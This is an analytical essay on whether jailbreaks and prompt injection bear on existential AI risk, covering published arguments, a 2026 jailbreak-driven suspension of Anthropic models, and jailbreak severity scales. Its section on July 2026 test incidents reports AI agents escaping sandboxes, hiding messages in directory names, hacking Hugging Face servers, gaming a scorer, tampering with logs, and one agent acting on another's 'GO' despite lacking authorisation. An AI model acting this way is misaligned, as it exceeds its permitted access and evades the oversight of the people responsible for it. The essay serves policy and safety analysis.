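### Safety depends on where a model is used

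The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this problem is permanent. They have compared trying to make a model that can't be misused to trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things (Berkman Klein Center, 2024). In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), they argue that the main defences against misuse must lie "downstream" of the model, where attackers use what it produces.

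Their example is a phishing attack on an employee of a large company. The attacker scans social media for personal details, picks a target, writes a personalised email and uses the login details that the victim gives away. A model asked to write the email has no way to distinguish marketing from fraud, because only the attacker knows what the email is for. If the developer made the model refuse all such requests, honest users would lose a useful tool. Giving the model a lot of information about its user would help it distinguish the two, but an attacker who hijacked the model could then steal that information.

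Narayanan and Kapoor would instead improve email filters, browser warnings, staff training and operating system security. They would counter biological weapons mainly by screening attempts to obtain materials. They accept that training models to refuse has reduced harmful output and slows casual attackers.

This argument is persuasive when every step looks innocent. It is less persuasive for a request to design a virus that would kill as many people as possible, since a model should clearly refuse it no matter who is asking. The weapon-related safety classifiers of 2025 and 2026 focus on dangerous subjects like this, though they also block some harmless questions from biologists.

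In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the question. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. An estimate of the chance of nuclear war, however, mostly reflects uncertainty about how events will turn out, which more observation is unlikely to resolve.

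People can defend almost any priority by multiplying a small probability by a huge loss. A one-in-10,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, which is far more harm than prompt injection has done. At one in ten billion, the expected toll is less than one death. We cannot tell from the evidence on adversarial prompts which probability is closer to the truth. But not knowing whether a risk is zero doesn't justify treating it as zero. When astronomers were unsure whether the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth, they kept measuring it.

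Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the risk to be low because a system has to behave well in minor roles before anyone gives it an important one, so flawed systems should fail early. They give the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem and think better AI can help to detect it. Developers sometimes train agents to maximise a single score over a long period, which is known to encourage cheating. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such agents to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended situations.

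One reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. It suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right for the opposite reason, because if AI is unusually powerful, it is especially important not to slow down defenders while their adversaries speed up. Narayanan and Kapoor have not changed their general position. The Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) introduces a newer essay in which they set out the downsides of such intervention.

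### Problems small enough to measure

Another objection is that research on adversarial prompts doesn't yet measure anything clearly enough to support large claims. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, compare this research with a decade of earlier work on image classifiers. Researchers published many defences for those classifiers, and later studies broke more than 50 of them, often with attacks that already existed when the defences came out.

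Those failures at least came to light, because the problem was well defined. Schwinn and colleagues write it as

δ*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x̃)), over all x̃ in C(x)

Here *x* is the original input, C(*x*) is the set of altered inputs the attacker may use, *f* is the model and *d* measures how much its output changes. The result, δ*, is the largest change an attacker can cause. An actual attack gives a lower bound on δ*, and a mathematical proof of robustness gives an upper bound. For an image classifier, C(*x*) might include every picture in which no pixel has changed by more than a small amount, and *d* is whether the label changed.

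Neither quantity is clearly defined for a chatbot. Attackers can type whatever they like, so C(*x*) has no natural limit, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. Researchers often use another language model to judge harmfulness, but Schwinn and colleagues cite studies in which such judges were often only slightly more accurate than random guessing. Some tests combine toxicity, copyright violations and other problems into one score, although some developers never trained their models to avoid reproducing copyrighted text.

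The paper recommends that researchers work on smaller problems whose results others can check. They could test whether a prompt makes an open model use a slur, which is easy to detect. Or they could train a model to reveal a secret key only when it receives a certain hidden input, and see whether an attack can find that input. Because the input is known to exist, a failed search would show a weakness in the attack, as it did in Carlini and colleagues' tests on GPT-2.

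By this standard, the claim that making a model misaligned "even once" would be devastating is too vague to test, because a model that swears and a model that tries to seize power would both count as misaligned. That is a good reason not to treat jailbreak success rates as evidence about extinction. But it doesn't show that the existential risk is low, and the paper expressly takes no political stance on the risks of language models.

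Researchers who choose measurable problems may also choose the wrong ones. Schwinn and colleagues admit that people, not automated searches, discovered that putting a harmful request in the past tense could jailbreak most leading models of the time. Real services also have filters and monitors that a simple test leaves out, and new models may make the test's results obsolete. A model that never revealed its secret key could still break out of its test environment when run as an agent. FAR.AI's 2026 leaderboard is a reasonable compromise because it scores each kind of harm separately, but developers can change the commercial services it tests at any time.

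### Why some people worry more about misalignment

Some people who take existential risk seriously also think jailbreaks matter less than other problems, because they worry more about models that misbehave without an attacker. Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed the plan for monitoring biology queries, took this view in his 2023 exchange with Aidan O'Gara. He wrote that even if his plan failed, he would be somewhat sceptical that many people should make misuse of developers' services their main concern. He was not discussing stolen or open-weight models.

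He considered four ways in which such misuse could do serious harm:

- **Hacking and persuasion.** Both would take a huge number of queries. Greenblatt expected society to notice before the damage became comparable to more than ten million deaths, and then to accept heavy restrictions on access to powerful models.
- **Biological attacks.** He was not convinced that AI assistance would make an attack that killed more than 100 million people much more likely. Attackers would still need to do physical experiments, and few competent people want to kill as many others as possible. He acknowledged that many people who know more about the subject are very worried.
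- **Unauthorised AI research.** If governments had to pause AI development, someone might use existing models to continue it in secret. Society might not notice in time, but he thought developers could detect large projects by checking random samples of queries.

O'Gara replied that if catastrophes are hard to cause, people should also worry less about a misaligned AI system suddenly killing everyone, and relatively more about arms races and permanent authoritarian rule. Greenblatt partly agreed, but thought these difficulties lowered the risk from misaligned AI less than one might expect.

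There is at least one good reason to treat the two risks differently. An attacker has to want a catastrophe, find a prompt that works and keep using it without getting caught. If a model learned a dangerous goal in training, every copy would have that goal from the start, without anyone having to find a prompt. But this doesn't show that models learn such goals, and Greenblatt's ranking depends on how likely one thinks that is.

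The practical disagreement was fairly small. O'Gara thought adversarial robustness should take up no more than 5 or 10 per cent of the research by people focused on AI safety, and he did not claim it was the most important problem. He expected the field to grow to about 10,000 people by the end of the decade, and doubted that its few popular topics could absorb them all.

### The test incidents of July 2026

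In July 2026, AI agents broke into real companies' systems during safety tests, which gave some evidence about whether serious trouble requires an attacker. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden text called the "flag". The agents were supposed to work separately in sandboxes without internet access.

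According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in earlier training runs had already got round both restrictions. They left files for one another in Artifactory, a system that supplied software to the sandboxes, and made it send requests to the internet for them. Staff rebuilt Artifactory in early July after the agents' activity crashed it, but those in charge of the repair did not realise that the agents had been using it as a message board. By 8 July, agents stuck on ExploitGym tasks had built a new message board by writing messages in directory names.

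Agents then searched other companies' systems for solutions. They used leaked credentials and previously unknown software flaws to run commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged the activity on 19 July, and the next day staff connected it to the Hugging Face break-in.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' conduct for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt summarised their findings in a separate post. About 1,200 agents used the unauthorised channel between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, they had a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task. They then worked together for days to make the test's scorer accept the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI says the work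 on the scorer was pointless because its version did not make the check the agents were trying to defeat.

OpenAI attributes the incident to four behaviours: cheating to earn a reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The researchers had asked the agents to hack and had deliberately reduced the safeguards, so OpenAI's account does not describe a jailbreak. It also does not involve an outside attacker or a planted prompt.

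However, the way agents influenced one another resembled prompt injection. One agent paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, having recognised that its task did not permit this. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. This does not fit the usual definition of an attack, because the message came from an agent on the same side rather than from someone trying to hijack a model. But the first agent followed an instruction from a source that had no authority to give it, and a person who had found the board could probably have exploited the same weakness. Other agents read the board and refused to take part.

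After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic reviewed its own hacking tests and said it found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The review looked for tests in which models had been able to reach the internet (PBS, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, 2026) and covered 141,006 test runs (Paganini, *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, 2026).

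The targets should have been fictional and isolated, but the test was misconfigured. Anthropic attributes the incidents to that mistake, not to an adversarial prompt. Paganini adds that the three models, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal prototype, behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. These cases are weaker evidence of misalignment than OpenAI's, because the models were assigned to break into the target. A model that continued after realising that the target was real would be more worrying.

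The OpenAI incident supports Greenblatt's ranking, although he helped investigate it, so he is not neutral. Its agents took serious, unauthorised actions that no outsider had tried to prompt, so resistance to outsiders' prompts would not have prevented the attack. The incident also weakens the objection that the existential argument relies entirely on things nobody has seen. Agents pursued a goal for days, spread it to other agents and restored their message board after staff had removed it. But the goal was a better test score and the damage was limited and repairable, which is still very far from a power-seeking system that nobody can stop.

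The evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view is mixed. OpenAI later found that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. The company also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it had not applied them to these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

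But Narayanan and Kapoor also expected dangerous behaviour to show up in minor roles before it could do much harm. A safety test should be such a role, yet these agents got out of one and into another company's servers. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed some of the activity in late May, but this early warning did not lead to an adequate response. The agents were also dangerous despite being ineffective, since they did real damage in pursuit of points they never gained. The usual ChatGPT instructions are themselves text in a prompt, so an attacker may be able to override part of the protection they provide.

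### How present harms could become existential

Someone who cares mainly about existential risk may still have reason to work on present harms. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argued that present AI can make other catastrophes more likely. For example, if AI makes it harder for the public to get reliable information, the world may be less able to contain a pandemic. They presented this as a hypothesis and traced possible causal paths, but did not measure how much risk each path adds.

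The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a slower route to catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. In what she calls a decisive risk, one overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, causes the catastrophe. In an accumulative risk, many smaller harms wear down political and economic institutions until a further shock causes a collapse from which society can't recover. Hacked infrastructure and AI-generated manipulation could both contribute, even if no single attack were devastating.

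Whether harms accumulate depends on how quickly people repair them. Suppose each year brings 100 equally serious attacks and society repairs half of the existing damage. The unrepaired damage will level off at the equivalent of about 200 attacks. It will keep growing only if attacks become more frequent or more serious, or if the damage slows repairs. Kasirzadeh's scenario needs something like this slowing of repairs, for instance because society has become too distrustful to agree on how to respond. Nobody has shown that prompt injection is having this effect.

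In their Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kasirzadeh that attention should move from a sudden takeover to gradual damage, including job losses, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. But her account relies largely on attackers, whereas they worry about companies and other organisations using AI to pursue their ordinary interests. They consider these harms extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. If they are right, better adversarial robustness would do little to prevent these harms, since nobody needs to subvert a model to use it for surveillance.

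### Whether warnings about extinction distract people

Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, then asked how worried they were about various outcomes. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. In every group, people worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

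This is good evidence against a simple version of the claim, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and one fear replaces another. It is much weaker evidence about governments, companies and funders. A survey participant can be very concerned about both problems, but a legislature has limited time, and a researcher who spends a year on biological jailbreaks can't also spend it on prompt injection. Participants also read just a few headlines, which is very different from being exposed to years of public debate.

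However, safety work also competes with work on making models more capable. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training, moved staff to security and alignment, and reported significant costs and delays to its frontier research. Much of the extra effort on safety came from capabilities work.

### Defences that serve both aims

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that stronger cybersecurity and better-protected infrastructure would help against both misuse and misaligned AI. OpenAI's response to the incident in its own laboratory supports this, because many of the measures would also limit what an outside attacker could do with a hijacked agent. Some other defences help mainly with either misuse or misalignment.

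| Defence | Against outside attackers | Against misaligned models |
|---|---|---|
| Giving each agent only the access it needs | A hijacked agent can steal or damage less | An agent with a bad aim can do less |
| Monitoring agents' actions and reasoning | Can reveal a hijacking while it is happening | Can reveal cheating or attempts to escape |
| Finding and fixing software flaws | Leaves fewer ways into a system | Leaves fewer ways out of a sandbox |
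| Training models to distrust unauthorised instructions | Makes prompt injection harder | Makes it harder for one agent to recruit another |
| Training models to refuse dangerous requests | Makes jailbreaks harder | Does little if the model has its own harmful aim |
| Training models to stop when a task is impossible | Does little against a skilled attacker | Removes one motive for cheating |

Access limits are the most attractive of these. If an assistant can read email but can't send anything outside the company, stealing data through an injected instruction is much harder, whatever the wording. The same limit applies if the model misbehaves without an attacker's involvement. But an assistant that can't send email is also less useful, so developers will be under pressure to relax the limit. Even a small exception can be enough to defeat it. Agents escaped OpenAI's sandboxes through a service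 meant to let them install software.

The two aims can also conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if developers make models useless for finding software flaws, defenders will lose a valuable tool while determined attackers train their own. Developers can try to give defenders special access, but attackers then have a reason to steal those accounts. Safety tests involve a similar trade-off. To find out how dangerous a model could be, OpenAI ran it with fewer safeguards than its customers get, and this made the July break-in easier.

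## How a government and developers judged a single jailbreak

In June 2026, one reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict two new AI models three days after their release, and Anthropic then withdrew both worldwide. The government and developers had to work out their response during the dispute, because developers had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was and governments had no agreed rule for when to act on one.

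On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and hosts its models, found a way round some of those safeguards. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic.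 Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

On 26 June, the department let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) called this "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

### What officials feared

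The government said little publicly about its reasons. Three days after the order, Hoefer (2026) noted in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the letter was not public and that most accounts were second-hand, often from people with a stake in the dispute. Reddie (2026) reported in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that officials had heard the jailbreak might let malicious users carry out cyberattacks with Fable.

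Hoefer also mentions a report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. That report had a single source, and Anthropic said nobody had raised the matter with it. The order's terms fit this fear at least as well as the fear of a jailbreak, because an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal can, and Mythos already had fewer safeguards to bypass. But the department may have used export controls simply because they were quick and already available.

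Anthropic and the administration were already on bad terms. In March, the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk after a disagreement about military uses of Claude, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*. The jailbreak might therefore not have led to the same order against a company on better terms with the government.

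Most of what the public knows about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, said that the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In a demonstration the company had seen, this turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already public. In a fuller account on 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Hoefer reports that at least one security researcher who saw the work called it defensive research and disputed that it was a jailbreak.

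### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic argued mainly that the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. It says that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. It also tested whether eight other models could demonstrate how to exploit one of those vulnerabilities, and all eight succeeded, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

If this is right, withdrawing Fable did very little to stop anyone from finding or exploiting those particular flaws. But the flaws that the Amazon researchers found show only the minimum their technique could do. The same wording might also have got Fable to find flaws that no weaker model could, and the comparison with Haiku would come out the same because it covers only the easy cases. Ruling this out would require testing the technique on hard targets where Mythos succeeds and other models fail. Anthropic says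 that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its post does not describe such a test.

The company also pointed out that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable, although the US government, AISI, private firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours looking. It classed the Amazon technique as a minor jailbreak. Fable's safety classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic calls these probably harmless requests the "safety margin". In its view, the technique had got some requests in this margin past the classifiers, but none of the dangerous ones they exist to stop.

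This is a little too generous to the model. In a more detailed list from early July, Anthropic includes exploit development among the "high-risk dual use" activities that it expects Fable's classifiers to block. Code that demonstrates how to exploit a flaw seems to belong in that category, not in the safety margin. Anthropic could reply that defenders routinely write such code to show that a flaw is real, and that a weak model could have written this example.

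Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, this "would essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. The company suspects that no developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak. The next month, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 even though AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing. This gives some support to Anthropic's argument, since a rule that allowed no jailbreaks would have stopped that launch too.

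But the government never said that this was its rule. It may have thought that a bypass matters more in a model with Mythos's abilities than in a weaker one, or that a new model should go offline until experts have assessed a reported bypass, which is roughly what happened.

Anthropic is the only source for several of the facts in its favour, including the comparison with weaker models, the thousands of hours of testing and the statement that the government had offered only verbal evidence. The claim about universal jailbreaks has some outside support, since FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also reported finding none for Fable in July. However, FAR.AI used fixed attacks, and its tests provide no evidence about the Amazon technique.

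### The case for withdrawing the model first

Officials had to decide before they could know most of this. On 12 June, when Fable had been public for three days, they had a report from a credible source that its safeguards had failed, and they knew the model behind those safeguards was exceptionally good at hacking. Anthropic had said that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had found severe vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser.

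They could not tell whether the technique would work on more dangerous requests or whether other people had already found it. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* argues that even limited jailbreaks are dangerous in high-risk fields and says that Russian criminals have already used jailbreaks for hacking. Anthropic could tell officials that weaker models had found the same flaws, but it had an obvious interest in saying so.

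A suspension is also easy to reverse, which a serious cyberattack may not be. Let *C* be the cost of suspending the model, *H* the harm that a serious attack would do, and *q* the probability that such an attack would happen without the suspension and that the suspension would prevent it. On a simple comparison of expected costs, the government should suspend the model if

*qH* > *C*

If *q* is 1 per cent, the attack has to be more than 100 times as costly as the suspension. For example, if two weeks without the models cost $500 million, the attack would have to do more than $50 billion of damage. An attack that large would be extraordinary, but officials who feared for power grids or banks might not have thought it absurd.

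If independent testers confirm that weak models can do the same things, and *q* falls to 0.1 per cent, the attack would have to do more than $500 billion of damage to justify the suspension. So the case for suspending Fable was strongest on the first evening and weakened with each day that testers found nothing worse. We think a suspension of a few days, with a clear list of what Anthropic had to show, would have been much easier to defend than one that lasted more than two weeks.

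Officials also had less drastic options. Anthropic was keeping customers' data from Fable for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. The government could have asked it to search those records for other uses of the technique and to block similar requests in the meantime. Instead, it sent a letter that, according to Anthropic, gave no specific details of the concern, which a developer would need to fix the fault quickly.

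*C* also includes some harm to security. Defenders use these models to find flaws before attackers do, so taking the models away leaves some flaws unfixed for longer. The order even covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had supplied specifically for defensive work.

### What Anthropic changed

During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new safety classifier aimed at the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. No outside group has published a test of that figure. The figure also covers only this technique, so it doesn't measure how often a new one would succeed.

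Anthropic admits that the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming and debugging, but gives no rate. Users had complained about Fable's strictness before the change, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. CyberScoop expects the change to make Fable even harder to use for defensive security.

When the classifier blocks a request, the service tells the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 is one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same flaws, so by the company's account the fix hardly changes what an attacker can learn about them. The fix is more useful if the technique would also have worked on harder flaws, which Anthropic's comparison doesn't rule out.

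The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic says the centre's researchers consider both sets "extraordinarily strong". If they thought the old safeguards were already that strong, it is even less clear why the model was kept offline for so long. In a public statement quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said only that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

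Neither side said what would lead to another suspension. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls in George W. Bush's Commerce Department, welcomed the end of the restrictions but wrote on LinkedIn that the administration's AI policy showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Anthropic agreed to give the government earlier access to new models and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. It also proposed a common severity scale for rating reported jailbreaks.

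### Anthropic's severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which has five levels from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below it. If "several" meant five, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1.

An assessor gives a jailbreak four scores and adds them up:

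- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Output that mixes good answers with many wrong ones scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to tell them apart.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
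- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they have it.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. It gets the full score if it is public, and 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted tester is keeping it secret.

If the capability gain is zero, the assessor rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known it is. Otherwise the total gives a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the weakness has no quick fix, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another.

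*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from either end of the scale. A public prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is a CJS-4, while a jailbreak that produces a database attack found in ordinary tutorials is a CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used logging software that let attackers run commands on other people's servers. The model behaves in essentially the same way in all three of Anthropic's imaginary cases, but the capability gain differs. Two cases are set in December 2021, when the flaw became public, and assume that no other tool could find it. A jailbreak that got a model to find it would therefore have greatly increased an attacker's capabilities. In the third case, someone jailbreaks a present-day model to find the same flaw. Every security scanner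 now detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is a CJS-0.

The 2021 version also shows why assessors need to be able to raise a level. A technique that could find only Log4Shell would score 0 for breadth, which would lower its total. But Anthropic says a single output can justify a higher level if it is severe enough, even when the technique is narrow or unreliable. Its example is a new, hard-to-discover critical flaw in widely used software, which closely matches Log4Shell in 2021.

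According to Anthropic, other models could do everything that Fable did when jailbroken with the Amazon technique. If so, the capability gain would be zero and the technique would be rated CJS-0. That rating is convenient for Anthropic, which drafted the scale just after the government had forced it to withdraw a model. Still, the scale would have given both sides something specific to test. Officials who thought the technique was dangerous could have tried to show that it let Fable do something other available models could not. In June, only Anthropic published such a comparison, and a rating will not settle a dispute unless someone independent checks the capability gain score.

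### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Kumari reports in *Explained* that this framework also rates jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards by four factors, and that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, in Tom's Hardware, adds that the Forum advises against relying on the ratings before then.

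Tom's Hardware calls the two documents "strikingly similar", though it could not confirm that Anthropic helped write the Forum's version. Both schemes add scores together, but they differ in details that matter for rare, severe jailbreaks.

| | Anthropic's draft (July 2026) | Frontier Model Forum, version 1.0 (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall result | Five levels, CJS-0 to CJS-4 | A rating from low to critical |
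| Highest capability gain | 4: expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | 3: abilities similar to those of a model without safeguards |
| Lowest breadth or scope | Works on a single vulnerability | Works for one action or target, and nobody can adapt it |
| Hardest to use | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Needs constant steering by someone with a lot of knowledge |
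| Hardest to find | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted tester keeps it secret | Takes a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure |
| Role of capability gain | Zero ends the scoring | Sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores |
| Room for judgement | Assessors can raise the level but not lower it | Jailbreaks with a zero still go through a platform's ordinary policies and security ratings |

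The Forum groups its factors into severity (capability gain and scope) and likelihood (ease of deployment and ease of discovery). A jailbreak gets the top score for scope if it works for at least two unrelated kinds of hacking, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware, without a redesign. AISI's universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 would probably score high on scope. They would score lower on ease of discovery, because AISI's testers had privileged access to OpenAI's monitoring.

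Suppose jailbreak A gives attackers little but is public and easy to use. It scores 1 for capability gain, 1 for scope, 3 for deployment and 3 for discovery. Jailbreak B unlocks everything the model can do on a single target, but only a few experts could find or use it, so it scores 3, 0, 0 and 0. A simple sum gives A 8 points and B 3. If the Forum's floor works as its name suggests, B's high capability gain would keep its rating from being very low, and the ceiling would limit A's rating. Anthropic's draft has no such floor, so an assessor would have to notice the problem and raise B's level by hand.

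### Measuring against a moving baseline

Both schemes rate jailbreaks on a scale, which is more useful than recording only whether somebody has broken a model. Working jailbreaks probably exist for every leading model, so knowing that one has been broken doesn't help a developer or a government choose what to do. A scale can separate a borderline debugging request from a prompt that unlocks a wide range of attacks.

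But a rating measures what one jailbreak adds to the tools people already have, so it can fall while the total danger rises. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched the February model Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of 70 tasks. If the same delay applies to Fable 5, a jailbreak with a large capability gain in June could have none by the following January. The rating would drop even though nobody had fixed anything, because anyone could download the same abilities, which is worse for the world than a jailbreak that only a few people know.

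A similar problem arises between closed models. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbroken model that helps knock a website offline. The jailbreak would get a low rating because attackers can already buy this service or use other language models with fewer safeguards. The least protected model therefore helps set the baseline for all the others. If two developers release equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, each can truthfully say that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing to what the other offers. Rating jailbreaks by what they add is reasonable for deciding which to fix first, but a low rating would be a bad reason for a government to leave both models online.

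### Failures that are rare and irreversible

Neither scheme covers biology, where a small group could most plausibly cause a catastrophe. One could extend the same four scores to biology, but capability gain would be much harder to measure. Testers can run exploit code to see whether it works, while the trials with novices took weeks and still left wide uncertainty.

Even for cyberattacks, the top levels of the scales begin well below existential harm. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that somebody is already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. People could probably recover from that, but anything worse would get the same rating.

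If each point on a four-point scale stood for a tenfold difference, adding points for severity and likelihood would be like multiplying the size of a harm by its probability, which is a sensible way to compare expected harms. But four points can express only a 10,000-fold difference. Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation, about 1.2 billion deaths, is 1.2 million times as many as 1,000 deaths, so the difference in deaths alone would take about six points. If the severity score stops at four, a very small probability can outweigh an enormous harm because the score can't reflect the harm's full size.

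Anthropic's rule about single severe outputs helps with this, and the Forum's floor would too, but neither can raise a jailbreak above the top level. Neither scheme scores whether people could undo the damage, although its designers could add such a score. Both schemes rate what an attacker can do with a jailbroken model, so a prompt that made an agent copy itself and resist shutdown would score no higher if the agent kept running after the attacker had gone.

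Both schemes also apply only after somebody has found and reported a jailbreak. This suits ordinary security work, where a developer expects some attacks to succeed and tries to fix the worst weaknesses quickly. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start putting preliminary defences in place as soon as it confirms the severity. That would be too late if the first use of an unknown jailbreak did irreversible harm.
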